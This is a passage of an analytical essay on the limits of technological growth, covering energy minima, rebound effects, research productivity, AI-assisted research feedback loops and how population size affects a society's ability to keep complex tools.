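The greatest weakness of Gurses's measure is that it leaves out heating, propulsion and moving objects between known places. It also excludes making ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertilizer, because the chemical reaction arranges the atoms without anyone specifying how. A fertilizer plant and a ship full of grain add nothing to Ω, although they greatly affect the range and rate of physical changes people can make. The efficiency of such work has to be judged against the minimum energy each task requires.

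Raising a tonne by 100 metres takes at least 980,000 joules, and a better design cannot reduce that. A good electric motor already turns more than 90 per cent of its electricity into motion, so a better motor could lift at most about a tenth more with the same energy. A counterweight or a descending load can supply some of the energy, but only because somebody lifted it earlier.

Steelmaking has more room for efficiency gains. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 6.6 billion joules per tonne of iron, a minimum set by the strength of the chemical bonds. Steelworks that start from ore use roughly 20 billion. At the minimum, which no factory reaches, they could make about three times as much steel with the same energy. People make about 1.4 billion tonnes of iron from ore each year, which requires at least about 1.5 per cent of humanity's energy supply.

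Not every task with bulk matter has such a minimum. Moving a load along level ground takes energy only because of friction and air resistance, and a better-insulated house needs less fuel to stay warm. Steelmakers can also melt scrap, which takes about 1.3 billion joules per tonne and doesn't require separating iron from oxygen. In these cases, people can use knowledge to save much of the energy, but they do so by removing an obstacle or changing the task, not by endlessly reducing the energy the original task needs.

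### Ephemeralization and rebound

In 1938 the American designer Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" for technology's tendency to do more and more with less and less, which he expected to continue until people could eventually "do everything with nothing". Fibre-optic cables, which replaced much heavier copper ones, are a good example of this tendency. It cannot continue all the way to nothing, because a loaf of bread or a steel beam still has to contain some matter.

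More immediately, people may respond to efficiency by using more of the resource. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists call this extra demand the rebound effect. If it exceeds the saving, total use rises.

Magee and Devezas (2017), in *A simple extension of dematerialization theory*, worked out when efficiency wins. Their preprint, *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), gives the condition for the total use of a material to fall:

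p − k + ε(k + g) < 0.

Here p is the yearly growth of population and g is the yearly growth of income per person. The technology improves at rate k, so each unit of the product needs k per cent less material and costs k per cent less each year. In this formula ε is the elasticity of demand (not an energy), which is the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls or their income rises by 1 per cent.

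Suppose population grows by 1 per cent a year and income by 3 per cent. The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Improvement k | Elasticity ε | Yearly change in material use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 15% | 0.5 | −5% |
| 15% | 1 | +4% |
| 50% | 1 | +4% |

When the elasticity is 1, the two k terms cancel. Extra demand then offsets every saving, and material use grows at the same rate no matter how fast the technology improves.

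Magee and Devezas applied the condition to 57 products, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware, and found that none met it. Computer hardware improved by more than 30 per cent a year but had elasticities near or above 1. Chemicals with a low elasticity, such as sodium, improved too slowly to meet it.

The test has weaknesses. Most of the data on chemicals end by 1972. The calculation assumes that material per unit falls as fast as price, which is reasonable for memory chips but not for aluminium, because a tonne of aluminium contains the same amount of material whatever its price. The calculation also appears to count population growth twice, because the figures for demand already cover total production. If population growth were counted only once, transistors and hard disks would be exactly on the boundary, but still no product would cross it.

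Data on 69 materials from 1960 to 2010 support the general conclusion, since use fell for only six of them. Asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium are toxic, and their use declined because of legal restrictions. Synthetic fibres largely replaced wool, and other materials probably replaced tellurium. Silicon use rose by 345 per cent after 1970, even though a transistor needed far less silicon by 2005 than in 1968. World economic output rose by 472 per cent over the same period, so silicon use fell only relative to the economy.

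### Energy, materials and economic output

Economists call it relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when resource use falls while output grows.

For energy, relative decoupling is well established. Between 1950 and 2025, humanity's energy supply grew sixfold while world economic output grew roughly 14-fold, so energy per unit of output fell by more than half. This trend continued in 2024, when energy demand rose by 2.2 per cent and output by 3.2 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency. But total energy supply was still rising in 2025, so the world as a whole had not reached absolute decoupling.

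The evidence for materials is weaker. The United States has used less steel, aluminium and copper since the late twentieth century, partly because it imports manufactured goods. Worldwide, production of cement and of minerals such as nickel and cobalt grew faster than economic output between 1960 and 2019. Elhacham and colleagues found that the mass of human-made objects was doubling about every 20 years, or growing by 3.5 per cent a year, at least as fast as the economy. People may be getting more value from each new tonne of material, but the rate at which they added material had not slowed by 2020.

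### How long efficiency could support growth

One way to compare information with bulk matter is to hold energy use constant and ask how long efficiency alone could support growth of 3 per cent a year:

| Task | Possible further gain | Years of 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting with an electric motor | 1.1-fold | 4 |
| Making iron from ore | 3-fold | 37 |
| Calculating with CMOS chips (Ho and colleagues) | 200-fold | 180 |
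| Switching logic gates at the thermal floor | 500,000-fold | 440 |

Our capability to handle information can still grow a great deal without more energy, and reversible computing might extend that growth beyond the last row. Our capability to handle bulk matter has only a few more decades of growth left at the same energy in tasks like these. After that, people would need more power, more recycling or different goods.

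The long periods for computing depend on demand growing modestly. If the rate of computation kept growing 2.8-fold a year, as the AI figures imply, with no additional power, the 200-fold gain would last about five years and the 500,000-fold gain about thirteen.

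## How tools are used to make better tools, and why the gains slow

Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous generation. This is an example of tool compounding, growth in which existing tools and knowledge help to make better ones. Capability might rise indefinitely this way without a larger workforce, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. Precision machinery shows how tools can produce better ones without passing on all their errors.

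### Flat plates

If a machinist rubs two rough metal plates together and removes the high spots, they eventually fit each other, but they may not be flat. One can be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. A third plate settles the matter. Let A, B and C be the height of the bulge in each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel, so if every pair fits,

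A + B = 0, B + C = 0 and A + C = 0.

A and C both equal −B, so they equal each other. They also add up to zero, so all three bulges are zero. Twisted plates, with two opposite corners high and the other two low, can still pass this test, so the machinist also has to turn one plate 90 degrees and fit the plates again.

The English engineer Joseph Whitworth publicised a version of this method in 1840. His workers spread colour on one plate, touched it to another and scraped away the metal wherever the colour came off. The scraper was a simple hand tool with no built-in accuracy, but it could correct any error the workers could find, provided it removed less metal at a time than the size of the error. They found the errors by comparing the plates with each other, so they didn't need a flat surface to begin with.

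### Screws and lathes

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw thread, the machinist uses gears to connect the spinning metal to a long lead screw, which moves the tool along at a steady rate. Henry Maudslay, a London engineer for whom Whitworth later worked, built influential lathes of this kind around 1800. Any unevenness in the lead screw reappears in the new thread, so the new thread should be no more accurate than the lead screw.

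Makers got around this by averaging errors over many threads. In the 1880s the American physicist Henry Rowland ground a screw inside a nut nearly as long as the screw, regularly turning the nut end for end. Misplaced threads pressed harder against the nut and wore down faster. If the errors in n threads are independent, their average is smaller by a factor of √n, so a nut that spans 100 threads can reduce the error about tenfold. Rowland used his screw in a machine that ruled about 14,000 lines per inch on polished metal, which then split light into its colours.

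Averaging cannot correct a screw whose threads are all 0.1 per cent too far apart, so the maker needs an outside standard. Many modern machines measure position with laser light, whose wavelength does not depend on the machine's accuracy, and a computer then corrects the errors.

These methods reinforced one another. Scraped plates gave lathes straighter guides, and lathes with straighter guides and better lead screws could cut parts for more accurate lathes. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, praised an engine cylinder 50 inches (1.3 metres) across because its bore was accurate to the thickness of an old shilling, roughly a millimetre. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory built a machine to shape metal mirrors up to 1.6 metres across to within about 30 nanometres. That is some 30,000 times as accurate as the cylinder, or 15 doublings in about 210 years.

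The later doublings of accuracy required much more supporting equipment. A steel part a metre long grows by 12 micrometres when it warms by one degree, so keeping its length within 30 nanometres means holding its temperature within 0.0025 degrees. Accuracy can also double only about seven more times before the errors are smaller than the spacing between atoms, which is about 0.25 nanometres in solid iron.

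### Combining existing tools

People also make new tools by combining old ones. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on this idea in 1998. With N ideas, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten ideas give 45 pairs and a thousand give 499,500. Some pairs are useful and become new ideas, which people can combine in turn.

But people have to test the pairs to find out which are useful. Suppose a society has 100 ideas, can test 1,000 pairs a year and finds that 1 per cent of them work. The first year's tests produce 10 new ideas, which create 1,045 new pairs, more than the society tested. The backlog grows every year, while the number of new ideas stays at 10. Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends on how many possibilities people can afford to test. In his full model, a growing economy pays for more tests, so growth can continue at a steady rate.

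In 2006, Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated a similar process with electronic circuits. Their program started with one simple logic gate and a list of useful functions, such as comparing or adding numbers. It wired components together at random and kept a circuit if it performed a listed function better, or with fewer parts, than any earlier one. The circuits it kept became components for later attempts.

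Several runs produced a circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs that adds two eight-bit numbers. About 10^177,554 functions of that size are possible, so a program that tried whole circuits at random would almost certainly never have found this one. The program that succeeded first found smaller circuits that were useful for something else. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate functions from the list, it no longer found the complex circuits.

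The history of machine tools fits this pattern, because flat plates and accurate screws were useful long before anyone combined them in a precision lathe. But the simulation leaves out Weitzman's main constraint, because a computer can test a small circuit with almost no resources, while testing a new alloy or engine takes material, equipment and time.

### The growth equation

Economists describe tool compounding with the equation

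dA/dt = c L^a A^b.

Here A is the stock of technology, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures the effect of existing technology. If b is positive, better tools speed up further progress, and if it is negative, progress slows because people have already made the easier improvements.

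Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c L^a A^(b−1). With constant research effort, this rate falls as A rises if b is below 1, stays the same if b equals 1, and rises if b is above 1. Each case in the table starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 3 per cent a year.

| b | Technology after t years | 30 years | 60 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.015t)² | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | e^(0.03t) | 2.5 | 6.0 | 20 |
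| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.015t)² | 3.3 | 100 | No solution |

When b is 1.5, technology becomes infinite after 67 years, which is physically impossible, so b would have to fall before then. When b is 0.5, existing technology does help, but growth slows to 1.2 per cent a year by the end of the century. Steady growth therefore requires tools to help make better tools in full proportion to how good they already are.

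Growth can also stay steady with b below 1 if research effort keeps rising. If effort grows at rate n, the growth rate c L^a A^(b−1) stays constant only when the increase in L^a exactly offsets the fall in A^(b−1). That requires

growth rate of technology = a × n / (1 − b).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, technology can keep growing by 2 per cent a year if effort grows by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth in technology fades. Capability then depends on a growing society, even though the tools themselves keep improving.

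### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If b equals 1, research productivity should stay constant. The paper measures effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. The OECD explains that this gives the number of scientists the money could have hired, not a headcount, because some of the money pays for equipment and materials.

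"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, uses computer chips as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year. The 2017 working paper version used spending data from 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers. The estimated decline in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

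The working paper reports similar declines elsewhere. For the United States economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell 41-fold. Research productivity also fell for most of the crops and diseases in the study, and in more than 85 per cent of a sample of companies. However, one of two estimates for cotton showed an increase, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s before it declined.

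These figures imply values of b, if a equals 1:

| | Growth rate of technology | Fall in research productivity | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% a year | 7% a year | 0.8 |
| United States economy | 1.5% a year | 5% a year | −2.4 |

Both values are below 1, but their consequences differ greatly. If research effort stopped growing, the equation implies that the rate of progress in chips would halve in 14 years, and chips would improve 32-fold in that time. The economy's growth rate would halve in about 20 years, during which productivity would rise by only 23 per cent.

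### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. The doubling around 2014 added millions of times as many transistors per chip as the doubling of the early 1970s, so it isn't surprising that more people were needed. Each unit of research effort added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. The objection is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the conclusion that constant effort would not have kept chips doubling every two years.

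Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the same year's research, although research can take years to have an effect and knowledge can lose its value. A fixed delay would make little difference to the trend if effort grew steadily, because it would reduce the relevant effort by the same factor at the start and the end. Loss of value matters more. When a pest overcomes a crop's resistance, for example, plant breeders have to work just to keep yields steady, and that work doesn't appear as growth.

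The most serious challenge is that growth may be a poor measure of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of researchers who develop better seeds that farmers never buy. Yields would stagnate, and the calculation would wrongly attribute this to the research. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead, using records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose, and so did breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but there was a decline in the growth that patents did not account for.

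Patents are also an imperfect measure. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and unpatented ideas may be more important and harder to find. The number of patents also grows more slowly than a firm's research spending. By the latest estimates, a firm that doubles its research spending gets about 40 per cent more patents, up from about 20 per cent in the late 1970s.

The kind of patent also matters for physical capability. Manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent to 12 per cent, while the share held by firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66 per cent. Some of these firms may design physical products that other companies make, but the shift suggests that much of the increase concerned information rather than bulk matter.

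The evidence on chips is the strongest, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on market share or on whether customers use it well. The value of −2.4 for the whole economy is much less certain, because it is calculated by attributing every obstacle to growth to a shortage of ideas. According to the blog Nintil, a later study using the same method found that research productivity was also falling outside the United States, in Germany and China.

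### AI as research labour

If research effort has to keep growing, software might supply it after the number of human researchers stops rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the growth equation to AI itself. In this version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train a model of given ability. Higher efficiency leads to more capable models, which help researchers raise efficiency further. If this loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even with no growth in staff or computing equipment.

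The calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled, so tripling efficiency takes about three times the effort.
2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities by about 7 points.
3. Those 7 points must in turn triple research effort for the process to sustain itself. That requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

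To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, 7 points would raise research effort by about 80 per cent instead of tripling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point.

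The threshold is just as uncertain. Other estimates that they cite put the growth of algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold a year. Research effort may also be growing faster than it was, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold changes a great deal with these inputs:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
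|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold (illustrative) | 31% |

If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the estimated gain of 9 per cent is already above the threshold.

The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first 12 points made engineers only 1.5 times as productive and the last 4 points supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the latest gain would be about 25 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The measurements make it more likely than not that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but they are not a reliable measure of its current strength.

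Even a strong feedback loop could stall if one part of the work falls behind. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total computation by 49.5 per cent, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. AI research also depends heavily on experiments. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. More AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same computers.

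Physical technology is likely to have more of these bottlenecks. In Weitzman's terms, AI can propose combinations very easily, but somebody still has to test them. AI can do the testing too where simulations are reliable, as with small circuits, but a new way of machining steel has to be tested on real steel with a machine to cut it. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that progress could accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while other fields lag behind. Extra researchers of any kind may also do less for the economy than their discoveries suggest if Fort and colleagues are right that ideas are not the main constraint on growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this possibility.

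AI could nevertheless weaken the link between technology and population. If computers did most of the research, L could keep growing after the number of people peaked. Capability would then depend less on the number of researchers and more on chips and electricity.

### Does technology level off?

The astronomer Robin Corbet thinks that technology will reach a plateau. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), he offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations although one could have spread across the galaxy long ago. His view, which he calls "radical mundanity", is that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, and that the technology of all of them stops advancing somewhat above our level. They never build Dyson spheres, and they stop exploring once they have met enough others much like themselves.

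Corbet gives several reasons to expect a plateau:

- *Research is becoming less disruptive.* A 2023 study found that new papers and patents displace earlier work less often than they used to. But the same study found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed fairly stable, and critics have since attributed much of the decline to missing references in the data. The rise in breakthrough patents also counts against it.
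- *Computing is slowing.* This is true of supercomputers, whose energy efficiency has barely improved since 2023. But slower growth need not end in a plateau. In the case where b is 0.5, the growth rate keeps falling and yet technology never stops improving.
- *New physics may have no uses.* Corbet sees no clear way to build technology from an understanding of dark matter, for example. He may be right, but known physics already leaves a lot of room for improvement in computing, though much less in making iron from ore.
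- *Americans use less energy.* Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. This is reasonable evidence that a rich society may not want ever more power, which is how Corbet uses it. It isn't evidence of a limit on capability, because people who do the same work with less energy have better technology. World energy use per person has also continued to rise.

The lack of evidence for other civilizations gives little further support. Corbet accepts that it could also be explained by civilizations being very rare, but he sets that possibility aside mainly because it would make humanity special. He says the weakest part of his argument is the assumption that every civilization loses interest in exploring, since a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

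But Corbet's conclusion doesn't require a hard ceiling. Civilizations may last for millions of years, and over such periods growth depends heavily on the value of b. With constant research effort and the value that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the American economy, productivity would grow only about 24-fold in a million years, which would look like a plateau from a distance. With the value for chips, technology would grow by a factor of about 10^24 over the same period, but physical limits would stop it long before then. Nobody can extrapolate a few decades of data that far with any confidence, but the calculation shows that a civilization could level off for practical purposes even if no law of physics prevented further growth.

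## How large a society a small agent's tools depend on

Research is only part of the work behind a tool. People also have to make it, run it, repair it and replace it, and someone has to train their successors. A phone's owner will never meet most of these people, and the phone's main chip gives an idea of how many there are.

### Behind one chip

A manufacturer builds a leading-edge chip on a disc of very pure silicon, in more than a thousand steps that take about three months. In the most demanding steps, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the disc with extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows fine detail. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts.

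ASML employs more than 40,000 people and buys from about 5,000 suppliers. A laser built by the German firm Trumpf produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Trumpf counts more than 450,000 parts in the laser alone, so large bought-in units must be counted as single parts in the figure for the whole machine. Zeiss, also German, is the only supplier of the mirrors.

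The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, had about 76,000 employees at the end of 2023. It also needs other firms' machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and light-sensitive chemicals that come mostly from Japan. Its customers design their chips with software from one of three main suppliers. Silicon makers melt their silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina where a hurricane stopped the mines in September 2024.

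The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the semiconductor industry directly employed about two million people in 2021. This figure leaves out most of the miners, power-station workers and teachers the industry depends on, but it includes many people who make simpler chips.

Each chip nevertheless takes little work to make. If a phone's processor costs $100 and the average wage along the supply chain is $25 an hour, the price can cover at most four hours of paid work. If two million people shared that work equally, each would do about seven thousandths of a second of it. A chip is cheap because its makers spread the cost of that expertise over a huge number of customers.

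This makes it hard to shrink the support base in proportion to demand. ASML sold 44 of its extreme ultraviolet machines in 2024. A world economy a tenth as large might want only four or five a year. Building them would take fewer assembly workers, but designing the mirrors would still take nearly as many optical engineers. The minimum size of a society that can make such a chip therefore depends mainly on how many different kinds of experts it needs, and much less on the hours of work in each chip.

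### The Tasmanian model

Anthropologists have studied a simpler version of this question, which is whether a small population can keep the skills it already has. Their best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. People across the strait on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

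The Tasmanians' ancestors seem to have had more tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from the record around 3,800 years ago, although some of the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

Henrich explained the losses with a model of imperfect copying. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but some learners do better through luck or experiment, and β measures how widely the results vary. With the distribution that the model uses, the best of N copies exceeds the typical one by β(0.577 + ln N) on average. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

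change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If the result is negative, the skill decays. The smallest number of learners who can keep it is e^(α/β − 0.577), which rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill:

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 6 | 230 |
| 8 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 91,000 |

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich left out children and older people and assumed that men and women learned different skills, so he put the number of learners, N, at about 800. In his model, a skill with a difficulty of 8 would decay among 800 learners but improve among 4,000. Simple skills could improve even while hard ones disappeared, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

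Some archaeologists have argued instead that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich compared them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who also hunted seals and birds and lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence that a harsh climate did not make complex tools useless, but the comparison covers only two places, and nobody had measured α or β for any of the lost skills.

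The equation is also hard to apply to modern industry. Because N appears inside a logarithm, multiplying the number of learners by ten raises the difficulty they can sustain by only 2.3 units. Even a billion learners could sustain a difficulty of only about 21, roughly three times the limit for 800 learners. If the model is right, it can explain why a small group loses a fishing net, but the gap between a net and a computer chip must have another cause.

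### Fishing tools in Oceania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the effect of population on tool complexity by comparing the fishing tools of ten island peoples around the time of early contact with Europeans. Islands have clear boundaries, so estimates of their populations and outside contacts are better than for groups on a continent. The ten peoples also shared a cultural ancestry and fished in similar waters. According to Ridley, Kline and Boyd scored each tool's complexity by counting its working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a baited crab trap with a lever scored 16.

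Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. Four of the ten peoples give an idea of the pattern:

| People | Population | Contact with others | Kinds of fishing tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Yap | 4,800 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. If each doubling of population between those two sizes had the same proportional effect, it would add about a quarter to the number of kinds. Yap had more kinds of tool than Manus, which had more people but was more isolated. This fits the idea that contact with other islands can partly make up for a small population. With only ten cases, a few unusual islands could change the result considerably.

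*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern in 40 groups that farmed or herded. Population size statistically accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts, with both on logarithmic scales. The risk of running out of food did not explain the effect.

### Virtual arrowheads and paper planes

Field studies cannot show that population causes the difference, because larger societies differ from smaller ones in many ways. In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his team at the University of Montpellier published an experiment that varied group size. They put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. After watching a demonstration, each man drew either an arrowhead or a fishing net on a computer in each of 15 rounds.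 The program scored each design by how much food it would catch, and everyone in the group could see the others' designs and scores before trying again.

Most players at first did worse than the demonstration. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were at least as good as the demonstrated ones, with little difference between these two group sizes. Larger groups were also more likely to keep both tools. By the last round, eight of the 15 two-person groups were drawing only arrowheads, the simpler tool, compared with one of the 12 sixteen-person groups.

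In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) calculated how many groups would drop the net if each player, regardless of group size, had an 80 per cent chance of choosing the arrowhead. The expected numbers were about ten of the two-person groups and fewer than one of the sixteen-person groups, which is close to the actual result. Players in larger groups did draw nets somewhat more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

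The experiment gives little reason to think that belonging to a large group made anyone better at making the net, the harder tool. Large groups kept the net mainly because they were more likely to include somebody who still made one. This effect is modest, but it is the one that matters for keeping a technology in a society.

Some experiments have found no advantage in larger groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew farther over successive generations only when people saw one participant's work, perhaps because several people's work was too much to remember. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), 570 people did a task in which they could combine earlier discoveries. People who worked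 alone in four sessions on separate days did better than groups, and better than chains of four people who each worked for one session and passed on their results. Work may therefore be more productive per hour when one person does all of it, since nothing is lost in handing it over. But this can only help with tasks short enough for one person to finish, like these laboratory tasks, and designing a modern chip from scratch would take more than a lifetime.

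### The reply from critics

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the strongest attack on the Tasmanian model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They doubted its central assumption, that people learn from the most skilled person available, because many studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or whatever is most common, there is no link between skill and population size. Henrich had allowed for some learning from parents. This slows the change in skill but doesn't alter the number of learners needed, provided that people still learn partly from the most skilled person.

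Vaesen and colleagues also argued that learners can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. A society that gets worse at making nets need not give them up, because it may need fewer fish if its population has fallen.

Their account of Tasmania is more damaging to the model, which predicts that the hardest skills should disappear first. They hold that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving them up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. If this account is correct, the model does not fit the case that inspired it.

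Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation for tool complexity. Only two, including the study of Oceania, supported an effect of population. Four others found that complexity was related only to environmental risk. People who depend on a few unreliable sources of food may need more specialised equipment, regardless of population size.

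Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, replied in 2020 that some of the negative studies were not independent because they used the same data. They also said that most had treated groups in contact with their neighbours as isolated, although the theory concerns everyone who shares information. They added that risk creates a need for complex tools, while population limits how well a society can meet that need. This distinction seems reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A large society with simple tools no longer counts against it, since its members may have had no use for better ones.

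Researchers still disagree about whether population size drives cultural complexity. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) rejected the idea and argued that the model requires implausibly high skill levels. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a later simulation study, calls the hypothesis "highly debated" and notes that it may work better for farmers than for hunter-gatherers. The experiments make it fairly likely that very small, isolated groups have trouble keeping rare skills. The evidence that population explains most differences between societies is much weaker, and none of it comes from societies close to the size of an industrial economy.

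### The personbyte

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that neither of the two supportive studies allowed for specialisation. When a village gets its first full-time blacksmith, fewer people know how to work iron, but the ironwork improves because the smith can practise all day. Modern industry depends far more on specialisation than on finding the best of many people who all do the same thing.

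The physicist César Hidalgo explained why in his 2015 book *Why Information Grows*. He coined the word "personbyte" for the most knowledge and practical skill that one person can hold. Anything that takes more than one personbyte to make requires several people who know different things and can work together. Anything that takes more knowledge than one firm can hold requires a network of firms, as with ASML and its suppliers.

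A product that takes 1,000 personbytes needs at least 1,000 people, however hard each of them studies. The real number must be higher, because everybody uses some capacity for things that others also know, such as language, arithmetic and enough of a colleague's field to discuss a problem. If half of each person's knowledge overlaps in this way, the product takes 2,000 people, plus any spare experts in case somebody retires or falls ill.

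Nobody has measured a personbyte, and doing so would be difficult because practical skill does not come in bits. The concept is useful because it explains why a small group can't make up for missing experts by working longer hours. It also suggests that an agent with powerful tools is small only in a limited sense. A phone's owner can use it with almost none of the knowledge needed to make it, but only because other people hold that knowledge.

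### Estimates of the minimum population

In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that maintaining the technology of the time would take between 100 million and one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quotes his upper figure, which is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. Together these places made nearly everything that advanced industry needed, so their population was presumably enough.

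Stross based the lower figure on the number of specialists. In the passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he suggests that civil aviation alone might need half a million people, and that designing and building a space suit takes hundreds or even thousands. A field with only 500 experts also has to train about 20 new ones a year, which implies 25-year careers, and it needs people to teach them.

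Stross did not say how many such fields there are, but his figures can be turned into a simple formula:

minimum population = number of fields × people per field ÷ share of the population that works.

If half the population works and each field has 500 workers, a society of 100 million people can staff 100,000 fields. Staffing them would take a population of 10 million with 50 workers per field, or 1 billion with 5,000. Nobody has counted the fields, but even if 100,000 is right, Stross's range corresponds to a tenfold uncertainty about their average size.

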